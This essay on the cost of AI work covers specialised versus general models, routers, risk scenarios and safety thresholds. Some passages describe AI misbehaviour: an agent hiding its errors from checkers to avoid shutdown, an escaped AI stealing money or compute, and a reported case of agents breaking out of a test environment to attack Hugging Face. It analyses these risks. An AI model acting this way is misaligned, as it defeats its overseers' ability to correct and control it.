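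Complex tasks are an exception, even with sharing across an industry group. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on vision tasks with few categories, and nearly all of that is worth automating fully. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on tasks such as identifying species, with more than 250 categories, but only about 6% of their time is worth automating, and only partially.

### From images to language

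The vision percentages are poor estimates for language models, which have different fixed costs. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a firm pays engineers $1.8 million to adapt a model to each task, whereas a client who wants a payment site only has to describe it to a language model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already sell the same models to customers in every industry, so language work is already much closer to the case in which the whole economy shares a system.

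Svanberg and colleagues accept part of this. They write that language skills carry over between settings much better than visual skills, and that firms often have plenty of text for training. They still expect many firms to need customised models because some knowledge is private. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted customers to send photographs of broken parts so that a system could identify the replacements. A general model would not have seen enough of that company's parts to identify them all.

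General models can now also interpret images, which could change the bakery's decision. If a model could judge ingredients from photographs for a cent each, 200 photographs a day would cost about $600 over 300 working days, compared with savings of $14,000. The bakery would no longer need its own engineering project, but somebody would still have to take the photographs, and the model would have to be accurate enough.

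The rising cost of accuracy applies to language tasks. A model that writes 90% of a payment site correctly may save a developer most of the work, but one whose output needs no checking may cost far more to build. Each bank also still has to pay separately to connect a model to its old software.

### One agent or many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler applied the idea of specialisation to AI as a whole. He argued that advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, rather than one general agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, even if no single part had all the skills.

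Drexler's economic argument is that people value an AI system for the work it does, and no single job needs every skill. A service that translates contracts doesn't need to be able to drive. A general agent would need all the functions of the separate services and a way to coordinate them, so combining them would not simplify the engineering. Separate parts are also easier to test, and developers can use one system to look for faults in another. Drexler thought people would probably still build general agents unless someone stopped them, but that these agents would add little to what services could already do.

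The writer Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition favours agents. Its target is a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, in which AI gives advice and people decide whether to act on it. Gwern's first objection is that people are slow. If a person's decisions take up a fraction h of the time a job needs, then however fast the AI becomes,

maximum speed-up = 1 / h

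If human approvals take half the time needed to build a payment site, an AI that does everything else instantly can only double the speed. As the AI gets better, a firm gains more by removing the person who gives the approvals.

Gwern's other objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment or spend longer on a difficult question, while a tool has to work with what it receives. An agent can also match any tool by only giving advice. Gwern therefore concludes that the best agent will be at least as capable as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

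That conclusion is about ability and leaves out price. A general agent can add up a column of figures, but a spreadsheet does it for almost nothing. Gwern's argument about speed is stronger because it gives firms a reason to pay for autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same commercial point, that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Spending on coding agents in 2026 supports this.

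But demand for agents is consistent with Drexler's model, in which services can include agents with limited tasks, such as one that plans, writes and tests a payment site and then stops. The remaining disagreement is about agents with open-ended goals. Someone who wants to get rich might pay a great deal for a system that can be told to "earn as much as you can", and might not want to assemble the same result from separate services. Drexler acknowledges that people may build such systems and that these systems would pose especially difficult problems.

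His model is now less accurate about how developers build services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, notes that developers now train a general *foundation model* once and adapt it to many tasks. Its example compares spending $1 trillion to automate each task separately with spending $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion per task. For 100 tasks, the separate systems cost $100 trillion and the shared model costs about $1.1 trillion. Automation would also come more suddenly with a shared model, because almost every task would go from unaffordable to affordable soon after someone paid the $999 billion.

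The essay still predicts specialisation, because large general models cost more to run. A translation service doesn't need the breadth of a model that manages a company, so its owner would adapt a general model and then shrink it. The result would be many specialised services derived from a few general models. Drexler's later account, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, and extends the discussion to language models.

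### Small models and routers

Agents do much of their work in small, repetitive steps, such as extracting a date from an email or filling in a form. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, argues that small models should handle most of these steps. According to the paper, a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token gives a similar factor of 10 to 25.

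The researchers propose that a company first run its agent on a large model and record what it does. The company would then group similar steps, collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and train a small model on each common type of step. The large model would remain available for difficult cases. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends the same division of work.

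A small model can cost more per task than a large one if few people use it. Suppose the small model needs a twentieth as much computing per task, but its chips are busy 4% of the time, while the large model's are busy 80% of the time. The cost per task is then the same, and if the small model's chips are busy any less, it costs more. The Nvidia researchers concede that a large model shared by many customers may be cheaper for this reason, and they consider the question unsettled.

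In *routing*, a program called a router chooses a large or small model for each request. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) collects the savings reported for earlier routers. One of them, RouteLLM, cut costs by a factor of about 3.7 on a conversation test while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On a mathematics test, it saved less and kept about 87%.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that an ideal router, which always chose the right model for each question, would cost 85% less than the best single model without lowering quality. But this calculation relies on knowing which models will succeed on each question, and a working router has to choose before that information is available.

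*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods under the same conditions, using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. Several recent methods, including a commercial router, did no better than always using the best single model, and could not reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. They often failed when only a few models could answer correctly. When at most three of 20 small models answered a question correctly, two of the leading routers chose one of those models less than a quarter of the time.

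A client can avoid the prediction problem by trying the small model first and using the large one only if it fails. Suppose the small model costs 30 cents for one page of the payment site and succeeds 60% of the time, while the large one costs $3 and always succeeds. If automatic tests catch every failure for free, trying the small model first costs an average of $1.50 a page, half the price of using the large model alone. As with Ergo, the saving disappears if a developer has to check each attempt for $20, because the average rises to $29.50 a page, compared with $23 for the large model alone.

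### The price of hand-offs

Dividing a job among several systems creates more places for it to go wrong. If a payment site has ten parts, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious error, the site has an 18% chance of at least one. A checker that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to about 5%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a general version of this result and cites measurements consistent with it. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central coordinator could check their work.

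*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that coordination added overheads of 58% to 515% in different multi-agent arrangements, compared with none for a single agent. Extra agents also helped less on tasks that one agent already did well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency does not rise steadily as the number of agents grows, although a clear structure can limit the overhead. A modular system that halves computing costs will lose that saving if its parts need twice as many tokens to share information.

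A general model avoids many of these hand-offs, and its users share its fixed cost. A training cost of $1 billion adds only $1 to each task if the model does a billion of them, while a specialised model that costs $1 million and does 10,000 tasks adds $100 to each. Specialisation therefore makes most economic sense when a task is common, changes little and has a clear boundary, because the system then has plenty of work and needs few hand-offs. If general models become cheaper, a specialised model must do more tasks to recover its fixed cost.

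### Hurricanes and proteins

Hurricane forecasting has most of the features that favour a specialised model. The kinds of input and output change little from storm to storm, forecasters have decades of weather records for training, and they can soon check each forecast against the actual weather. One forecast also serves everyone in a storm's path, which spreads the fixed cost of the model over many people.

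Even with a very accurate model, a weather service might automate only part of its forecasting, using the model alongside other tools and leaving the final forecast to its staff.

In protein design, a general model and a specialised one might work best together. The general model could propose new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and the specialised one could reject poor candidates before a laboratory tests them.

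Suppose that 10% of the general model's designs bind to their targets and that each test costs $500. Each success then costs $5,000 in testing. A specialised model that raised the success rate to 20% would save $2,500 per success. If running it cost less than that, the laboratory would have a reason to buy it, even though the general model can design proteins without it.

### What could go wrong

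The choice between a general agent and separate services affects which dangers are most likely. If one agent controls a company's money, software and communications, it can use all three to pursue a goal that its owners did not intend. For example, it might hide its errors from the people who check its work so that they don't shut it down. A service that only reads invoices could do much less to pursue such a goal, though its errors can still lead the company to pay the wrong people.

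With many narrow services, the more likely failures are accidents and a gradual loss of oversight. One service may pass on an error that the next uses unchecked, and the damage may spread before anyone can trace it. Gwern's argument about speed applies here too, because a firm that waits for human approval at every step will be slower than its rivals. People who approve thousands of correct decisions may stop reading them and eventually lose the skill to spot a bad one.

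Drexler lists further risks. Criminals could use powerful services, and companies could sell services that harm the people who enjoy them. Someone could also use AI development services to build the kind of general agent that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Linked services might also begin to act like an agent that nobody designed. For example, pricing, advertising and purchasing services could together pursue sales in ways that none of their owners had approved.

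Separate services can check each other, but the protection depends on how different they are. If two systems each miss 10% of dangerous errors independently, both will miss only 1%. But if both are built on the same foundation model, they may miss the same 10%. A check by an unrelated model would be safer, but the buyer would have to pay to connect and maintain another system, and would see the benefit only when the first one failed.

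## Which dangers require cheap AI

Some harms that people fear from AI would take only one success, such as the design of a lethal virus, so even a system that almost nobody can afford might cause them. Others would take ordinary work repeated millions of times, and these usually depend on AI being cheap.

The system that spends $600,000 to build a payment site would have no clients at that price. But if it could also find a way into a bank's payment system for the same amount, and a thief could then steal $50 million, a single success would earn the thief a large profit.

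Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew this distinction to decide what their forecast should cover. In some disaster scenarios, a superintelligent system performs an exceptional feat once, such as killing everyone with engineered viruses or microscopic robots. In others, AI does work that people can already do, but at a scale that displaces them. They call cost "irrelevant" to the feat, because someone needs to pay for it only once. Their 0.4% forecast covers only AI that does most work cheaply. It is not an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2043, because an AGI too expensive to meet their definition might still perform the feat.

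According to AI Impacts, human-level AI at any cost is relevant to how people will respond to it and whether it will use illicit means to get resources and cause destruction. Human-level AI at human cost is relevant to the labour market, very fast economic growth, and "legitimate AI development" that turns into an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The word "legitimate" matters because a system that steals its computing power can run even if no one thinks it is worth the price.

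Neither source works out how low the price must be in each case. "Irrelevant" is also too strong, since somebody still has to pay for the one success. A one-off harm is affordable if

cost of an attempt × number of attempts ≤ what the attacker can spend

A bulk harm requires each use to be worth its cost to whoever pays:

cost of one use ≤ what that use earns or saves

| Scenario | Who pays | How cheap AI has to be |
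|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Employers | Below the lowest wage workers would accept, with checking included |
| Explosive growth | Investors | Cheap enough for its earnings to pay quickly for more AI |
| AI speeding up AI research | A few AI companies | Possibly several times human cost |
| One catastrophic attack by a rich state | The state | Up to billions of dollars in total |
| The same attack by a poor group | The group | Perhaps thousands of dollars in total |
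| Mass fraud or persuasion | Criminals or campaigns | Below the average gain per target |
| An AI that funds itself | The AI | Below what it can earn or steal |

### Jobs and growth

Employers will compare the price of AI with the pay workers would accept, which may be less than they earn now. A developer who faces competition from a $5,000 system may cut the price of a payment site from $6,000 to $4,000. The system then has to cost less than $4,000 to replace the developer, who has already lost a third of the fee. People may also react long before AI is cheap. A student who sees a system build a site for $600,000 may decide not to train as a developer.

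Explosive growth requires cheaper AI than job loss does. AI that cost as much as people would add workers to the economy but leave no surplus to pay for more AI workers. Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $3 million, and its work is worth $200,000 a year after running costs. The hardware pays for itself in 15 years, so reinvesting all the income would increase the number of AI workers by about 7% a year. If the hardware cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in eight weeks. The number of AI workers could then double every eight weeks or faster until chip factories, electricity or customers ran short.

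### Attacks, fraud and escaped AI

A rich state that wants one catastrophic weapon could spend billions of dollars on it, so the price of AI would rarely stop it. But it could also hire experts, so expensive AI adds to the danger mainly where experts are scarce or unwilling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this case in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model meets if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. There may be only hundreds of these specialists, and if all of them refuse to help, the price of the AI can't be compared with the price of hiring one.

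Price can determine whether a poor group is able to use AI in an attack. If the AI work for an attack costs $20 million, a group with $20,000 has to wait for the price to fall a thousandfold, which takes three years if costs fall tenfold each year. The developer has already paid for training, so the group doesn't have to. The group still needs materials, equipment and practical skills, which cheaper AI does not supply.

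Mass fraud is profitable only if the average target brings in more than it costs to contact them. Suppose a scam succeeds with one person in 10,000 and earns $2,000 from each success. Each conversation is worth 20 cents on average. Using human scammers at $1 per conversation would lose money, and so would using AI at 90 cents, but AI at five cents would be very profitable. This kind of fraud therefore needs AI that is much cheaper than people. By contrast, someone who wants to trick a single finance director into transferring $20 million could afford a very expensive system.

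Mass persuasion is similarly limited by what a campaign will pay for each changed vote. Ten million conversations would cost $500,000 at five cents each and $10 million at $1 each. A rich campaign might pay either price, so cheap AI mostly increases the number of groups that can afford to attempt mass persuasion.

An AI that has escaped its owner may have to rent computers. If it costs $10 an hour to run and can sell its work for $50 an hour, it can pay for five copies, including itself. If it costs $100 an hour, selling its work won't cover the rent, but it might steal money or computing power.

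An AI that misbehaves while its owner is still paying to run it needs no income. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was presumably paying for the agents' computing.

### One success, thousands of attempts

Like bulk harms, a one-off harm may require cheap AI if one success takes many attempts. If an attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in 10,000, a success costs $10 million on average. A state could pay that for a single weapon design, but most criminals could not.

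Checking an AI's attempts may cost more than generating them. If 1,000 candidate designs each need a $100,000 laboratory test, testing them all costs $100 million, even if the AI is free. Sometimes an attacker gets only one attempt because a failure would alert the defenders. If the plan has a 1% chance of success, having money for more attempts doesn't improve that chance, so the attacker needs a more reliable AI rather than a cheaper one.

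A proof is much easier to check. In October 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A computer could check OpenAI's proof, which needed to be found only once. Such a result shows what a model can do at a price its developer will accept, but not whether a customer could afford to use the model for everyday mathematics.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes is weaker evidence. CNN reported in October 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. At an assumed $50 each, those roughly 20,000 agent-hours would cost $1 million, which a large company can easily spend on one discovery. But the system's function was still unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, also said the finding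 was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, so it is unclear how much the agents discovered by themselves.

An expensive discovery can also cause large-scale harm if it is easy to copy. Suppose using AI to find a flaw in widely used software costs $600,000. If criminals use the flaw against a million computers, the discovery costs 60 cents per computer. They can carry out the attacks with ordinary software, so the harm spreads cheaply even though the AI remains expensive.

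### What "financially feasible" has to mean

One well-known argument about AI risk includes price in its first premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six claims about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
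2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some deployed systems do seek such power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

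Carlsmith gave the first claim a probability of about 65%. He put the probability that all six claims are true at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022.

"Financially feasible to build" could mean merely that somebody can pay for training. If a government spent $100 billion to train a system that then cost $1 million an hour to run, the system would still count as financially feasible to build in this sense. The forecasts Carlsmith cites in support don't settle the meaning. Cotra's model estimates when a project could afford the training compute, while the survey asked AI researchers to estimate when machines will do every task "better and more cheaply" than people. Carlsmith writes in a footnote that he would favour the survey's standard as a more precise threshold, but that the threats he describes could arise even if AI systems didn't meet it.

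The price matters more for the claim about incentives. Carlsmith asks whether the incentives would be strong "especially on a widespread scale". He assumes that people will want to automate these powerful abilities, and discusses whether they would use systems that plan and understand power or some other kind of AI. That assumption is reasonable if AI costs about as much as people, but much less so if it costs a thousand times as much, because few companies would then use it for ordinary engineering or business strategy.

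However, a human wage is a poor limit on what AI could cost for some of the tasks on his list. A government might pay a thousand times a general's salary for military plans better than any general's. A few expensive systems in powerful positions could therefore be enough to make the later claims true, although widespread use would require a much lower price.

"Feasible" can have either meaning as long as it keeps that meaning throughout the argument. Suppose there is a 65% chance that some government can afford such systems by 2070, which includes a 40% chance that they also cost no more than people. Suppose the incentives for widespread use would be strong in 90% of the cheap cases and 20% of the expensive ones. The chance that the systems are feasible and the incentives strong is then

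0.40 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 41%

Someone who combined the 65% with the 90% would get 58.5%, and would overstate the probability of the whole argument by more than 40%.

In 2026, this ambiguity matters less for software than it did when Carlsmith wrote. Successful AI runs on METR's software tasks cost about 3% as much as human work, so companies have a reason to use AI widely as soon as it is reliable enough. The ambiguity still matters for physical work and for long tasks that need a lot of human checking.

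### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster AI research could bring forward every other danger that depends on better or cheaper AI. It takes a great deal of work, as a bulk harm does, but it may not require cheap AI because the buyers are a few companies with very large budgets.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff and AI use.

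METR's main measure combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's models improved on it 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

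Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double while compute grows at its old rate. If algorithms supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

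Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments don't increase, making algorithms improve two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Sustaining that pace takes still more labour, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

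An example gives some idea of the price a company could accept. If it employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, multiplying their labour by ten would take the work of at least 9,000 more.

| Cost of AI compared with people | Yearly cost of the extra labour |
|---|---|
| 3% | $270 million |
| The same | $9 billion |
| 5 times | $45 billion |
| 100 times | $900 billion |

A leading AI company could easily afford the first of these and might consider paying $9 billion or even $45 billion, but not $900 billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI at human cost would add little, because a company could hire people instead. Cotra answers that Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. AI gives each researcher the equivalent of ten days for every day, whereas a larger staff would have to divide and coordinate the work. If she is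 right, AI could accelerate research even at several times human cost, and AI Impacts' condition of human cost is too strict.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments. His example uses this equation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

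Tripling the rate of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only three times as much if research compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but training compute is separate from the compute used for experiments.

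AI still matters under his correction, because faster researchers would be the reason for buying the extra compute. But the acceleration costs more, because the company has to pay for more experiments as well as for AI labour. Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute, since cheap AI labour would achieve less without that compute.

### Cost in company safety thresholds

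Some of AI companies' thresholds for stronger protection depend on cost. In the April 2026 version of Google's framework, a model reaches the automation level only if it can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The acceleration level has no cost condition and requires only that using the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

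Google recommends its strictest security for the automation level, because a thief with enough computing power could use a model at that level to build much more powerful ones. But the level's cost condition is based on what Google pays its own researchers. A state might steal a model that costs ten times as much as those researchers and consider the expense worthwhile. That model would not meet the automation level, and it would meet the acceleration level only after someone had used it to speed up progress.

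The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy also offers two ways to meet its threshold for AI research. The first requires that models be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". The second requires that AI progress double for reasons that plausibly include automated research, and sets no cost limit. If a research staff costs $1 billion a year, AI that did the same work for $4 billion would meet Anthropic's first condition but probably not Google's. If AI costs fall tenfold each year, AI reaches five times human cost about eight months before it matches human cost.

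Anthropic uses "double" to mean twice the overall rate of progress, not twice the productivity of researchers. In the policy's example, effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years.

In 2026, the condition without a cost limit was the one that mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed their early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. As the policy allows, it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

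The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no cost limit in its capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A superhuman AI research scientist could reach the "Critical" level even if it cost $1 million an hour. The other way to reach "Critical" is for OpenAI to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, over a sustained period. That would require AI research that OpenAI could afford in large amounts.

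For weapons, the companies specify the attacker's resources instead of the AI's cost. Google's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that help "low to medium resourced actors" cause severe harm. Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical training and another for well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. These descriptions distinguish poor attackers from rich ones, but they don't specify how much of their money attackers would have to spend on running the model.

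A model can also cross such a threshold after its release without any change in what it can do. If designing a weapon takes $20 million of computing, a poor group could afford it once cheaper chips and better software cut the cost to $20,000. Google's framework calls for a new assessment of a later version when the model has new capabilities or performs materially better. A fall in price alone would not seem to require one, although Google says it may update its protections based on what it learns after release.

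## How running costs affect the number of copies and who controls them

The effect on the world of a system that can build payment sites depends on how many copies can work at once and who owns the chips they run on. An argument that predates today's reasoning models holds that the first human-level AI will arrive as a huge workforce, because training takes so many chips that they can afterwards run an enormous number of copies. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the creator of the first human-level system could use the computing power that went into it to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He feared that so many copies could outmanoeuvre humanity by thinking fast and coordinating well, even if none of them was more intelligent than a person.

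The basic formula is

copies = available compute / compute per copy

If a training run uses 10^31 FLOP and each copy of the model needs 10^15 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain, then a copy uses about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The compute that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, a number similar to Karnofsky's.

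Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and running it takes 2, so chips that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds can later produce 3D/T tokens a second, regardless of the number of parameters. GPT-4 was trained on about 10^13 tokens. If training took 100 days, the same chips could produce 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for about 260,000 copies that each write ten words a second. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar estimate of 300,000 copies. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects the chips that train a future model to run "millions of instances of it", each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

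If each copy of a model needs more compute, a company can run proportionally fewer copies. Suppose a company's chips can run 5 million copies of a model. If its successor has to write 100 times as much reasoning to do the same work, the chips can run only 50,000 copies at the old pace. The company could instead keep all 5 million and let each take 100 times as long. Amodei's copies would then slow from 10 to 100 times human speed to between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The total work done per day is the same either way, but a client waiting for one payment site would prefer the faster copies.

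### How many AI workers the chips could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the company could run about 7 million digital workers on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100 chips for running models. The researchers used this figure and ChatGPT's traffic to estimate that GPT-5 could produce 19 trillion tokens a day.

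Converting tokens into workers is harder. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5's output equal to the thinking of 80 million people. A second method uses METR tasks. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so by this measure its output matched the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. The estimate of 7 million workers combines the two methods, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. A third method, dividing OpenAI's compute by the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000 workers, which is about 70 times fewer than 7 million (the article says 500 times, which doesn't fit its own figures). The METR conversion is the most useful of the three because it measures finished work, although it covers only software tasks.

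A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run. They started from projected shipments, between 2025 and 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. That hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

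With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many. The choice of model therefore affects the size of the workforce as much as several years of chip production does. Better hardware also increases the number of agents by more than the gain in raw speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold.

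A single company could still have a very large workforce. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its compute, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together, they would have as much thinking time as 50 million people.

These counts don't measure how much the copies would achieve. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that progress might stall even with millions of virtual researchers, because somebody has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that running many agents in parallel adds dramatically to what AI can do. METR's experience with the NanoGPT speedrun supports them, since extra runs tended to look for the same improvements. A million copies could build a million payment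 sites much more easily than they could finish one research project a million times as fast.

There may also be too little paid work for all the agents. If the leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Unless demand grows much faster than it has so far, prices will fall and some agents will have nothing to do.

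### If each use needs more compute

The large-workforce argument looked weaker after OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, whose scores rose as they used more compute on each question. Toby Ord examined the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought in February 2025. He revised the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London.

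Ord starts from evidence that ten times as much compute per question often improves a model about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. The February version turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Developers could get similar gains by spending more on training or on longer reasoning, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. Each tenfold increase in reasoning length may make the first human-level systems up to ten times as expensive to run. These systems might cost more than human workers at first, which would give safety researchers and governments time to examine them before employers could use them widely.

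Higher running costs would also make stolen models less valuable. Ord calculates that a model like GPT-4, writing 1,000 tokens per answer, would need roughly ten billion answers to use as much compute as its pre-training did. At the 4 billion messages a day that Epoch AI estimated for ChatGPT, that would take less than three days. A thief competing with ChatGPT would therefore save little by stealing the weights (the model's parameters), because nearly all the cost would come from running the model. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, whose users also have to pay to run them.

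In October, Ord added "somewhat" to both claims because they do not cover someone who wants only a few answers. A group that needs help with one biological weapon can spend heavily on each question and still have a small total bill. Longer reasoning may then make more models capable enough for the group's needs, including older and smaller ones that it can download for free. The same trend can therefore make theft less attractive to a business competitor and more attractive to a terrorist.

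A rich client can buy a better answer by paying for more reasoning, whereas everyone who used the same pre-trained model got roughly the same quality. Each extra customer would also add more to an AI company's costs, which would remove some of the advantage of serving many customers and might leave room for smaller companies. Governments would find it harder to follow AI development by watching the largest data centres, because a company can run a model across many sites much more easily than it can train one that way.

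### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Both laws use training compute as a guide to what a model can do. By Ord's rule of thumb, however, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if it used about 700 times as much compute per task. A task that normally costs ten cents would then cost $70, which many people could pay for an important task, though few businesses would pay it for every email.

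In practice, extra reasoning often stops helping long before it reaches 700 times the usual amount. The February version described the effect on thresholds as "breaking" the strategy, while the October version says only that it will "complicate" it. Ord softened the claim because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems are still likely to be above the threshold. A threshold would miss some dangerous uses of smaller models but would still identify most leading models.

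Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, compared with about 30 by the start of 2027. Raising a threshold would reduce the number covered but exempt more of the models that are dangerous when they reason for longer.

Ord considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models that developers have trained to reason at length. He also suggests testing what models can do with a large budget for each task. Testing is better in principle because it measures ability directly, though regulators would have to decide how large a budget is enough. European regulators could adopt such tests under existing law, but California's law does not allow for the change. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute.

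### If the spending goes into training

Developers can also use long reasoning to produce training data, by distilling an expensive model's correct solutions into a new model that needs less reasoning. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, developers repeat this process, using extra compute to amplify each new model's ability before distilling it again.

DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a network that suggested moves with a search program that used its suggestions to look many moves ahead and find better ones. DeepMind had the combined program play 25,000 games against itself, trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and then repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program with search was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale used to rank players, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without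 search, the network still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

If language models improved in the same way, most of the expected effects of costly reasoning would reverse.

| | More compute at each use | More compute in training |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at launch | Few | Many |
| Cost of the first human-level systems | Possibly above a human wage | Probably below it |
| Stolen or open weights | Less useful at scale | More useful |
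| Training-compute thresholds | Miss some powerful systems | Cover them, but perhaps only at release |

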